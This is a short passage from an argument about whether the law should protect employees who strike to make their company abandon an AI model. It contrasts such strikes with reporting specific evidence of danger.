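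Employees who strike to make the company abandon a model are trying to control the company's decision, not only their own part in it. They may be right to strike, but the law would have to equally protect employees who struck because they thought a slower release would lead to deaths, and a court has no good way to choose between the two forecasts. Employees with evidence of a specific danger have a stronger claim to protection for reporting it than for shutting down the project themselves.
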